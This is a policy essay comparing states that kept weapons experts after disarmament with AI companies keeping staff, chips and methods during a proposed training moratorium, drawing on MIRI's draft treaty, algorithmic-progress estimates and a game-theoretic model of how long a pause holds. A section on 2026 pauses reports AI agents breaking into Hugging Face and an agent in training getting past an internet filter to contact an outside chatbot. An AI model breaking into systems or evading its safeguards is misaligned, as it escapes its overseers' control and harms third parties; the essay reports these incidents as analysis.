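After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors destroyed Iraq's weapons facilities and removed the nuclear material it could have used in a bomb. Iraq at first tried to hide the whole programme, then admitted parts of it as inspectors and defectors exposed them. It kept many of the scientists. After the 2003 invasion, an American-led team called the Iraq Survey Group searched the country. Its chapter *Nuclear* opens with Saddam Hussein's wish to keep the scientists together at the atomic energy commission "in order to pool their skills and have them available when needed". Universities also took in former weapons staff and some of their equipment, though the Iraq Survey Group found no sign that the universities had helped any effort to build a bomb.

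A history on exportcontrols.info describes intense suspicion among outsiders that Iraq had kept its weapons design teams so that it could restart its program. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program*, written before the invasion, went further and concluded from the intact teams and Iraq's evasions that Iraq would try again if it got the chance. United Nations inspectors left in December 1998, and nobody could check what the teams were doing until inspectors returned nearly four years later.

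In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, though the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. The best-known evidence for the judgement was a purchase of aluminium tubes, which some analysts thought were for enriching uranium. The agencies also cited Iraq's efforts to re-establish its group of weapons personnel. That month President George W. Bush told an audience in Cincinnati that Saddam Hussein had held many meetings with his nuclear scientists. In March 2003, two weeks before the invasion, the head of the IAEA reported that three months of renewed inspections had found no evidence that the programme had revived.

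The Iraq Survey Group's findings showed that the inspectors were right. The group judged that Iraq had not worked on weapons design since 1991, and it found no capability to make the uranium components of a bomb. It also found that Iraq's ability to rebuild the programme had steadily decayed, although Saddam Hussein wanted to preserve the skills. He hoped to recreate some of his weapons once sanctions ended, mainly because of Iran.

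Rivals were therefore right about why Iraq kept the teams but wrong about what the teams were doing. Even the scientists were guessing at the teams' purpose. In *War and Decision*, Feith quotes investigators who found that some scientists believed the teams existed to rebuild the programme, but none could produce an order or a plan. Feith, a senior Pentagon official who supported the war, treats Saddam's instruction as confirming their belief. The evidence supports the view that Saddam had a hedge, but not that he had a programme.

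An intact team is weak evidence of rearmament if a state with no plan to rearm would probably keep one too. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a country is rebuilding its weapons at 30 per cent, and assumes that a country doing so would certainly keep its team. If a country that was not rebuilding would keep one 80 per cent of the time, finding the team raises the estimate only to about 35 per cent. If such a country would keep one only 20 per cent of the time, the estimate rises to 68 per cent. An agreement that allowed laboratories would put analysts in the first situation, where they would learn almost nothing from finding a laboratory and would have to rely on other evidence.

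### Iran's successor organisation

The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) is the clearest official account of Iran's early weapons work. It cites information that work under the AMAD Plan, led by Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, stopped in late 2003. Staff recorded everything they had done, then cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces to leave little evidence of what they had been used for. Fakhrizadeh later set up the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research (SPND). Iran denied that the AMAD Plan had existed.

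The IAEA concluded that Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating weapons work until the end of 2003, and that later work was not part of a coordinated effort. Iran modelled a nuclear explosive on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, but the agency called the calculations "incomplete and fragmented". Iran had also developed fast detonators that would suit a bomb but have some civilian uses. The agency found no credible sign of weapons-related work after 2009.

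Inspectors reached this conclusion with limited help from Iran. In February 2012 they asked to visit a building at the Parchin military complex, where they suspected that Iran had once installed a chamber for testing explosives. Before they got in, satellite pictures showed workers covering the building, replacing its walls, demolishing others nearby and scraping the ground. The director general entered the building in September 2015 and found no chamber. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for explosives, but samples did not support this. The agency said the alterations had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there.

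The United States and Israel disagreed about what remained of Iran's weapons programme. In 2007 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had halted it in 2003, and in March 2025 the director of national intelligence still told Congress that Iran was not building a bomb. Israeli leaders thought that SPND kept the programme alive. In 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of AMAD records from a Tehran warehouse. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, who named Fakhrizadeh on television, presented the archive as proof that Iran had preserved its knowledge for later use.

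Assassins killed Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, and Iran blamed Israel. Agahi (2026) recounts in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?* that Iran's parliament then passed a law requiring the government to enrich uranium to 20 per cent, use more advanced centrifuges and restrict inspectors if sanctions relief did not come. Iran had lost an expert, but its programme then grew and inspectors could see less of it.

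In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and scientists, and the United States joined the attacks on the sites. According to Mediafax's *20 de milioane de dolari pentru secretele Iranului* (2026), Iranian authorities announced the deaths of six nuclear scientists at the start of the war, and the Israeli military then confirmed nine. Agahi cites reports of at least 14. Israel's ambassador to France argued that losing senior people would badly damage Iran's ability to rebuild. Some experts replied that Iran had replacements, though they would need time to gain experience.

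The two countries went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. In early March Israel bombed Minzadehei, an underground site near Tehran. The Israeli military said nuclear scientists had secretly moved their work there after the first war. Later that month an air strike killed Ali Fouladvand, SPND's head of research, whose wife had died in an attempt on his life the previous June. Iran International's *Research chief of Iran suspected nuclear weapons program killed in airstrikes* (2026) notes that Iranian media called him an ordinary citizen. By October satellite images showed cars and trucks back at Minzadehei. The Times of Israel's *Satellite photos show ‘significant’ renewed activity at Iranian nuclear site* (2026) reports that an American research institute thought Iran might be trying to restore a weapons capability there. Iran denies seeking nuclear weapons.

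Almost nobody outside Iran can check its nuclear work. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*, 2026). In the following weeks inspectors could still visit only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. On 19 November four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The agency cannot locate 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade.

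Iran says inspection has become dangerous. The United States is offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, including its scientific staff and their movements. *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (Business Times, 2026) reports Iran's complaint that the reward could tempt inspectors to spy for Washington. Iran also accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks. The IAEA says it will try to protect confidential information. Strategists expected inspection and survival to conflict in a disarmed world, and Iran is a real case in which that conflict involves people as well as buildings.

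Iranian and Israeli sources agree that Iran's nuclear knowledge has survived. Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear industry will survive war and strikes* (2026), from Iranian state media, argues that force cannot erase what institutions have learned. Ephraim Asculai, who spent four decades at Israel's atomic energy commission, told Arutz Sheva, in *The threat from Isfahan*, that Iran still had all the personnel and knowledge it required, and that the damage might delay it by only two or three more years. Both had reasons to say so, Press TV to show defiance and Asculai to argue for continued pressure. But if they are right, a rival that attacks retained expertise may have to attack repeatedly.

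### What made retained expertise alarming

| Case | What the state kept | Declared? | Who could inspect | What rivals concluded | Were they right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Protection research at FOA | In outline | IAEA, for nuclear material only | Little sign of alarm | Yes |
| South Africa | Enriched uranium, former specialists | From 1993 | IAEA, with wide access | The bombs were gone | Yes |
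| United States, biological | Defensive research at Fort Detrick | Mostly | No foreign inspectors until 1991 | Some Soviet officials thought weapons work continued | Mostly wrong |
| Soviet Union, biological | A larger secret programme | No | Nobody until 1991, and the main military sites remain closed | Suspicion after 1979, certainty after 1989 | Yes, but they long underestimated it |
| Iraq | Scientists and some equipment | Incompletely | UN inspectors, except from 1998 to 2002 | Iraq was rebuilding its programme | No, though Saddam did want to keep the skills |
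| Iran | SPND, records and experts | Iran denied any weapons purpose | IAEA in part, and hardly at all since June 2025 | US agencies thought weapons work had stopped; Israel thought it continued | Unsettled |

Openness is the obvious explanation, and the contrast between South Africa and Iraq partly supports it. Both governments had hidden a bomb programme, destroyed evidence, and later claimed truthfully that no programme remained. South Africa revealed its bombs before inspectors exposed them, then let the inspectors check its records against its uranium. Iraq usually admitted things after someone else had found them, so each admission suggested that more was hidden.

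But American openness did not fully prevent Soviet suspicion, and India objected in 1996 to laboratory work that the nuclear powers openly planned. Soviet secrecy prevented alarm for years, so in the 1970s hardly anyone abroad worried about Biopreparat, the most dangerous institution in the table. Other countries' objections are therefore a poor measure of how dangerous a retained laboratory is.

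A bad reputation clearly hurt Iraq but hurt South Africa much less, although South Africa's government had also lied for years. This may be because outsiders could see, without entering a laboratory, that South Africa's reasons for having a bomb had disappeared. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending and apartheid was on its way out. In Iraq, the man who had ordered the bomb was still in power, and Iran still had the same political system.

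Rivals' suspicions track existing hostility more closely than formal alliances. Sweden belonged to no alliance, and its research caused little alarm. The four cases in which rivals suspected the worst all involved governments that were already enemies. Although the United States and Israel both regard Iran as an enemy and share a good deal of intelligence, their agencies judged SPND differently for years. Israel is a small country within range of Iranian missiles, so it had more to lose by waiting for certainty.

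The experts' work explains little of how rivals judged them. FOA's research on protection was closer to bomb design than any post-1991 work the Iraq Survey Group found in Iraq. Nuclear material seems to have mattered more. Rivals stopped worrying about South Africa's designers once its uranium was under inspection, while analysts who thought Iraq was again trying to enrich uranium were more suspicious of its scientists. Iran has experts as well as uranium that nobody can find. These cases support separating laboratories from plutonium and enriched uranium, because expertise looks much less threatening when rivals know where the material is.

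How rivals read these laboratories seems to have depended most on hostility and on whether inspectors could check what was disclosed. The cases cannot show which matters more, because hostile governments also tended to be secretive, and attacks gave them more reason to be.

How rivals acted on their fears depended on whether the country they suspected had nuclear weapons. When the United States and Britain learned about Biopreparat, they sent a diplomatic complaint to the Soviet Union, which had thousands of them. Iraq and Iran had none, and their enemies bombed them. After disarmament, a former nuclear power would lose some of this protection, though Russia or China would still be far harder to attack than Iraq.

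### What six cases can't settle

Six cases are too few to distinguish between four explanations, and they are not a random sample. People know about Biopreparat because insiders defected, about Iraq because an invading army searched it, and about the AMAD Plan partly because of stolen records. The table leaves out any weapons team that a government kept without being discovered, as well as laboratories that disarmed quietly and caused no dispute.

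The nuclear programs in these cases were also small. South Africa had six simple bombs, and Sweden, Iraq and Iran had not finished one. None had a laboratory like Livermore or Sarov, with thousands of staff and a record of hundreds of tests. A rival might reasonably worry more about a laboratory like that than about Sweden's FOA, because the larger laboratory could do more once it had fissile material.

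The biological cases involve great powers, but a biological laboratory is a different kind of hedge from a nuclear one. It can grow the agent for a weapon from a small sample with equipment that also makes vaccines, so it doesn't need a separate facility comparable to a plutonium plant. This makes it closer to a virtual arsenal than a warhead design laboratory alone would be. It also makes cheating easier to hide, so the Soviet record may exaggerate how badly rivals would monitor nuclear laboratories.

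The main rivals did not disarm on the same terms in any of the nuclear cases. Israel kept its weapons while it watched Iran, as the United States did while it watched Iraq. Supporters of a hedge have in mind governments that have all disarmed, kept laboratories and agreed to let inspectors in, which no pair of rivals has yet tried with any weapon.

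## What AI laboratories could still do during a training moratorium

No government has banned large AI training runs, but researchers have drafted agreements detailed enough to show what a company could still do under one. One of the most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely, possibly for decades. The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform.

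| Kind of training | Operations | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Small run | Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Medium run | 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it in writing |
| Large run | Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Above 10²³ | Banned |

The cap is low compared with the computation used to train recent models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ by 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a level at which they did not expect models trained with 2025 methods to be dangerous, and left some margin in case methods improved.

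The draft restricts research as well as training. The reason is easiest to see by supposing that it made only large training runs illegal.

### What a company would keep

A cap on training would not require a company to dismiss anyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. David Luan, then head of an Amazon research laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very expensive training run. By comparison, perhaps 80 people designed American warheads in the 1970s.

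The company would also keep its methods, many of them unpublished. These include the design of the model, the choice and cleaning of its data, and ways to divide the work among thousands of chips. Some of this knowledge is probably tacit, but much of it is in code and data files, which a company can copy exactly.

An AI laboratory could keep its existing models in use, since the draft deliberately lets people go on benefiting from them. It could also improve them without a large training run. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were made by training existing models further, and this improved results on some science and mathematics tests roughly as much as ten times more computation would. Better instructions can improve a model's results without any training. Existing models could also help with research on new ones. Scher and colleagues thought in August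 2025 that existing systems did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much, but newer models are stronger, so that judgement may no longer hold.

Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, as long as inspectors could monitor them. The draft measures computing power in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A data centre running 100,000 of them at the same efficiency would take less than three hours, and could finish a banned run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about two months. Scher and colleagues considered a stricter agreement that would scrap the chips and the factories that make them, so that anyone who cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided that monitoring could work well enough to let people keep using existing AI.

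A cap on each run also does not limit how many runs a company conducts. The same data centre could complete about eight runs a day at the cap, or hundreds of smaller ones. The draft partly addresses this by counting a large search for the best training settings as a single run. But a researcher with a new idea often needs only a small experiment to see whether it is promising.

### How fast the computation needed falls

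Because of algorithmic progress, a fixed cap gradually allows more capable models. Estimates of the rate of this progress vary widely. Anson Ho and colleagues calculated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. They looked only at pre-training, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from a huge amount of data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites similar figures from other sources, including a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic.

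Later estimates are higher. In 2025 Ho and colleagues put the rate at about sixfold a year, this time including some of the training that follows pre-training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compares these and other estimates and gives very wide ranges, from 1.5 to 64 times a year for the 2024 figure and from 2 to 50 for the 2025 one. Its author guesses that the true rate is about 10 times a year, and probably between 2 and 50.

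The highest figures for algorithmic progress are in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The post takes several scores on a set of tests and measures how quickly the least computation any model had used to reach each score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across the scores is a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. Both figures measure progress in catching up with a capability that some model already has.

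A commenter on the full version of the post objected that the results for individual scores ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which suggests that the method is unreliable. Newer models may also do better on tests because companies train them with those tests in mind. The author agreed that nobody should trust the exact number, and expected about 20-fold for the next year, with an 80 per cent chance of between 2-fold and 200-fold. When the author left out two models that the commenter suspected of distorting the results, the average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16. The commenter accepted that threefold was too low an estimate for catching up, and predicted a fall of about 13-fold in one case over the following year.

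### From a banned run to a legal one

Suppose a capability takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations when a moratorium begins, and the cap is 10²⁴. Methods would have to become 500 times more efficient before a company could legally reach that capability. If the computation needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, this would take log 500 ÷ log *r* years. A further hundredfold gain would bring the run below 10²², where the draft requires no approval.

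| Yearly gain (*r*) | Estimate | Years to fit under the cap | Years to need no approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 1.5 | 2.6 |

These figures depend on the cap never changing, the rate staying steady, and researchers being able to work as before. Above all, they depend on progress continuing at past rates without large experiments, which is doubtful.

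Past progress happened while companies were also using far more computation, and the two may not be separable. Epoch AI describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. At 10¹⁵ operations, the older design needed 6.3 times as much computation to match the transformer. At 30 times that scale, it needed 26 times as much. If the trend continued to 10²³ operations, the gap would exceed 20,000-fold. Much of the measured progress could therefore have come from using a few good ideas at ever larger scale, which a cap on computation would prevent.

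Gundlach and colleagues' results imply a gain of about 2.2 times a year at the scale of 10²³ operations. At that rate, the 500-fold improvement would take nearly eight years. But they extrapolated the trend from experiments no larger than 10¹⁸ operations, so this estimate is also uncertain. Epoch AI's author thinks that better data explains much of the rest of the progress. A company could keep improving its data during a moratorium, but it would still need training runs to check how much the data helped.

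A cap would also make it harder to know which ideas work in large models. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A company could still test an idea in a run just below the cap, which is the size that matters if it wants to reach a banned capability legally. But it would be less sure what to do in its first large run after the moratorium ended.

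The rates of 16 and 60 probably overstate how fast a company could reach a capability that nobody had when the moratorium began. Matching an existing model is easier because developers know that the goal is possible and can train a small model on the larger one's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 per cent of the computation. A company that had already trained its 5 × 10²⁶ model might gain little from making a smaller copy, but its competitors could gain a great deal. A company pursuing a new capability would have no such model to learn from, so a rate of 3 or 6 is a better guide.

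Progress could be faster if existing models took over much of the research. It would accelerate if training efficiency more than doubled each time total research effort doubled, because each improvement would help produce a larger one. According to an Epoch AI article, published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Its author thinks a shortage of computation would probably hold back such acceleration, but does not rule it out.

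An AI laboratory differs from a weapons laboratory mainly because its research during a ban can improve the forbidden product itself. After disarmament, a weapons laboratory would mostly be trying to keep the ability it had, and even a better design would need nuclear material and a factory. An AI company could come out of a moratorium able to train a better model than the one it had given up, and it might reach the banned capability before the moratorium ended without breaking the cap.

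### Why the draft restricts research too

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a limit on computation much like MIRI's and concludes that the limit would not pause AI development, even if it were below what companies commonly use. Better data and algorithms would still produce better models.

Scher and colleagues agree, and give three reasons for restricting research. One is that steady progress in AI methods would force inspectors to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. The draft lets anyone own as many as 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. If methods improved threefold a year, keeping the same level of protection would mean lowering that limit to about five chips after one year and two after two years. MIRI's summary describes an H100 as 3 to 10 times as powerful as most consumer computers, so within about four or five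 years the limit would fall to the level of a typical home computer. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

Progress can come in jumps. One estimate is that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors might have little warning of the next jump. Somebody might also find an entirely different way to build AI that needs few chips, and a limit on chips would then achieve little.

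The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. The restrictions also cover research on spreading training across many small sites and on better AI chips and ways of making them, because both would make training easier to hide. A division of the coalition's technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Countries could not fund, teach or publish the banned research. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue if it did not advance general abilities.

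Each country would need an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted subjects, track where they worked next, and place auditors in former AI laboratories. Whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. The coalition would keep a list of approved training techniques, and inspectors would check the code of every medium-sized run against it. An unfamiliar technique would be evidence that someone had done banned research. Some of these measures resemble proposals for monitoring retired weapons designers, and Scher and colleagues cite the Moscow centre for former Soviet weapons scientists as a precedent.

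These measures would probably work well against a large company. Most researchers want a legal job, and a project with thousands of chips and hundreds of staff is hard to hide. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find. Permitted research causes a different problem, because a method invented to improve a medical model might work just as well in a general one. Inspectors would constantly have to judge whether permitted work was honest, the difficulty Barnard and colleagues foresaw in 1946.

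### How a moratorium would end

The MIRI draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that the restrictions might end once researchers had a track record of several years of solving AI safety problems and experts agreed on how to control a superintelligence. A country could withdraw earlier with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its "supreme interests", but it would first have to hand over or disable its monitored chips and chipmaking equipment. Its companies would keep their staff and methods but could not quickly restart large training runs. The chips would therefore be of little use as a hedge to a country that followed the rules, though a country that broke them might still have its chips.

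Finke looked at eight sets of treaties, covering nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none specified when its purpose would be fulfilled and its limits could end. For AI, Finke recommends a five-year agreement under which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and serious harm to society. If governments could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw because of extraordinary events with four months' notice. Finke bases that period on the fastest construction of a major AI data centre so far, so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement began to build one.

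Finke recognises that, with a fixed date, companies confident that governments would not renew the agreement could spend the time before it expired preparing to develop AI faster. With no limits on research, five years of threefold annual gains would make methods 243 times more efficient, and sixfold gains would make them almost 7,800 times more efficient. A training run at the cap could then match one that would have taken 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations five years earlier in the first case, or 7.8 × 10²⁷ in the second. Companies could apply the same methods to much larger runs as soon as the cap ended. Raising the limit gradually, as Finke prefers, would reduce that jump.

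### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have paused some of their own training, which gives a little evidence about restarting. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that in July 2026 AI agents the company was running broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning meant to prepare a model for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving rewards for success. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Six days later, it began to release its new flagship model, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful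 AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

Anthropic's pause was also partial. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. It published this on 31 August and released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the next day, according to 9to5Mac.

OpenAI stopped more of its work in September, after an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company ended that run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with tests and other uses that gave them access to tools. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in its additional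 safeguards. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that it had also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

The summer pauses show that a company can resume training within weeks if it keeps its staff, chips and plans, but they are weak evidence about a moratorium that lasts for years. Each company chose what to stop and when to start again, and much of its other work continued. Staff had no reason to look for other careers, and no inspector restricted their research. The pauses were also too short to show whether progress would slow without large runs. Even if methods improved sixfold a year, they would improve by only about 7 per cent in two weeks, and an outsider would not notice if that improvement stopped. After five years, some of the people who knew how to do a very large run might have left, and those who remained might have better methods that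 nobody had tried at full size.

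## Whether AI laboratories kept at work would reassure or alarm rivals

An AI company that kept its staff, chips and methods through a training moratorium could restart large runs within weeks, perhaps with better methods than before. Such a laboratory might discourage other countries from cheating, because it could respond quickly, but it would also be well placed to cheat.

### Why researchers might keep working

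Most supporters of a slowdown want the extra time for safety research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing AI in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models then were too weak to deceive people or attack computers in any serious way. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what goes wrong, and that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger. He wants companies to slow development but keep training models.

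People who want a halt also need researchers. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose a worldwide moratorium that would last until experts had good reason to think progress could safely resume. They expect this could take decades of dedicated research.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a plan between these two. The group, which writes detailed scenarios about AI, expects superintelligence in 2030 if governments do nothing. Its "Plan A" would delay it to 2040. The United States and China would make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when models matched the best human experts, and restart five years later. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* calls this an arms control deal that still advances research on controlling AI.

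Inspectors would also need experts, because someone would have to judge whether a computing job described as drug research could have produced a general-purpose model. The 1946 consultants on atomic energy made the same argument, and AI methods change faster than bomb designs did.

### What a rival would fear

A rival could fear that a laboratory was secretly improving its methods, and such advances would add up over a long moratorium. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That might protect the public for a while, but a rival government would worry about the withheld capabilities.

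Limiting laboratories to safety research would help less than it seems, because safety research often makes models more useful too. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on human judgements of its behaviour, partly to make it follow people's wishes. An inspector enforcing such a limit at the time would have had good reason to approve the research, but OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

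The leading country's laboratories would cause the most suspicion. Amodei says pacing would preserve the American lead, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. A Chinese official could easily read this as a plan to stop China from catching up. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares, at a valuation near $1 trillion, only days before it called in June for slower development. The American blogger thezvi is also doubtful, and argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence and so pushes others to race.

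### One laboratory for everyone

Some people would replace national and company projects with a single international laboratory. In 2023 the British investor Ian Hogarth proposed in the *Financial Times* that experts do the most dangerous AI research on an "Island", a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks. Governments would outlaw all other attempts to build the most dangerous AI systems. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis made a fuller proposal that year in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Their consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would share the benefits. Companies could still build AI for narrow purposes.

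A single laboratory would have no rival to race against and would simplify inspection. Any other large project would be illegal, so inspectors would not have to judge whether its purpose was legitimate. The 1946 plan for an Atomic Development Authority relied on the same advantage.

The country hosting the laboratory could seize it, just as host countries could have seized the atomic plants in that plan. Giving copies of an AI model to several countries would prevent any one of them from having a monopoly, but each could then secretly develop its copy further. Hausenloy and colleagues left aside the question of whether governments would ever agree to their consortium.

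According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Plan A would instead have several companies in several countries develop AI slowly and openly, and concentrated power is among the dangers it is meant to reduce. A joint laboratory might appeal more to a country that was behind, because its scientists would learn what the leader knew. The leader would have to give up its lead at the start in return for untested protection.

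### How long a pause could hold

The economist Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) is the most detailed analysis of how retained research affects a pause. Its mathematical model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. AI capability is measured from 0, where AI can do the engineering work of machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or picking up methods the leader has already found. Each country's computing power doubles every six months, but its research capacity doubles only once a year because of diminishing returns.

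Gan defines catch-up time as the number of months the leader could stop completely and still stay ahead. It is longer than the follower's six-month lag, because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. Suppose the leader is 10 units ahead. The follower gains 0.34 units a month from its own research, and diffusion closes 13.2 per cent of the remaining gap each month. At first the follower gains 1.66 units a month, a speed that would close the gap in six months. By the time the gap is 5 units, it gains only 1 unit a month, and catching up takes 12 months altogether. If *G* is the gap, *a* the follower's own research speed and *δ* the rate of diffusion, then:

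catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ

If both countries obey a pause, the gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing chips. A follower that waits before cheating has more computing power to cheat with, so it catches up faster once it starts. In Gan's example, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leader has to notice a secret advance and respond, even though its lead seems unchanged.

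Gan then asks how long both governments would pay for enough monitoring to prevent cheating. He values keeping the pause at 2.5 for each country and an open race at 1.0 for each. A secret advance that the rival does not answer is worth 3.2 to the country that cheats and 0.6 to the one that keeps waiting. If inspectors have a 32 per cent chance of detecting the cheating in time for the rival to respond and start a race, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than keeping the pause.

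As the catch-up time falls, inspectors have to search harder to keep the same chance of detecting a violation. This raises the cost to each country from 0.86 at the start to 1.80 after two years. Neither country will accept a cost above 1.5, which is how much more a pause is worth to it than a race. The cost passes this limit after 18.9 months, and the table shows how other assumptions change that date.

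| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55 per cent of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing | Never |

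A slow restart is a reason to keep laboratories open. At the original monitoring cost, governments need at least 6.9 months to catch a cheat and respond. The follower's catch-up time starts at 12 months, so a leader that needed more than about five months to restart its research could not support the agreement even on the first day.

But the model also supports restricting what laboratories do. Gan assumes that both countries stop research on capabilities during the pause. If they kept improving their methods threefold a year while their computing power grew fourfold, the effect would be the same as computing power growing twelvefold a year, or doubling about every 3.3 months. As a rough comparison, the agreement would then hold for not much longer than the 10.9 months in the table.

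Restricting only the follower would give the leader more time. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises the initial catch-up time to 13.5 months, and halving diffusion raises it to 14.9. Chip export controls and better protection of trade secrets might have such effects. But a follower that expected to do badly in a race would gain less from this kind of agreement to prevent one, because a pause would preserve the leader's larger share of control. Gan's 55 per cent case shows how quickly that could shorten the agreement, though he does not combine it with restrictions on the follower.

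With matched safety research, by contrast, both countries would promise to do the same amount and let inspectors check. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this cuts the risk of catastrophe by 32 per cent. He applies that cut to the 10 per cent risk assumed in the game, which raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less reason to cheat and more reason to pay for monitoring. The agreement still lasts longer than in the original example if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27 per cent. However, both countries must keep safety laboratories running.

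The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than any of the dates. If both countries freeze their capabilities while their capacity for research keeps growing, a country that cheats later will catch up faster. In Gan's model, an agreement that also stopped countries from adding chips would prevent this. The dates depend on the values of the four outcomes, and Gan says no evidence guides the two main inputs to them. He takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgement. He also assumes that a follower which overtakes a paused leader has gained something decisive, even though in his example the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top level first.

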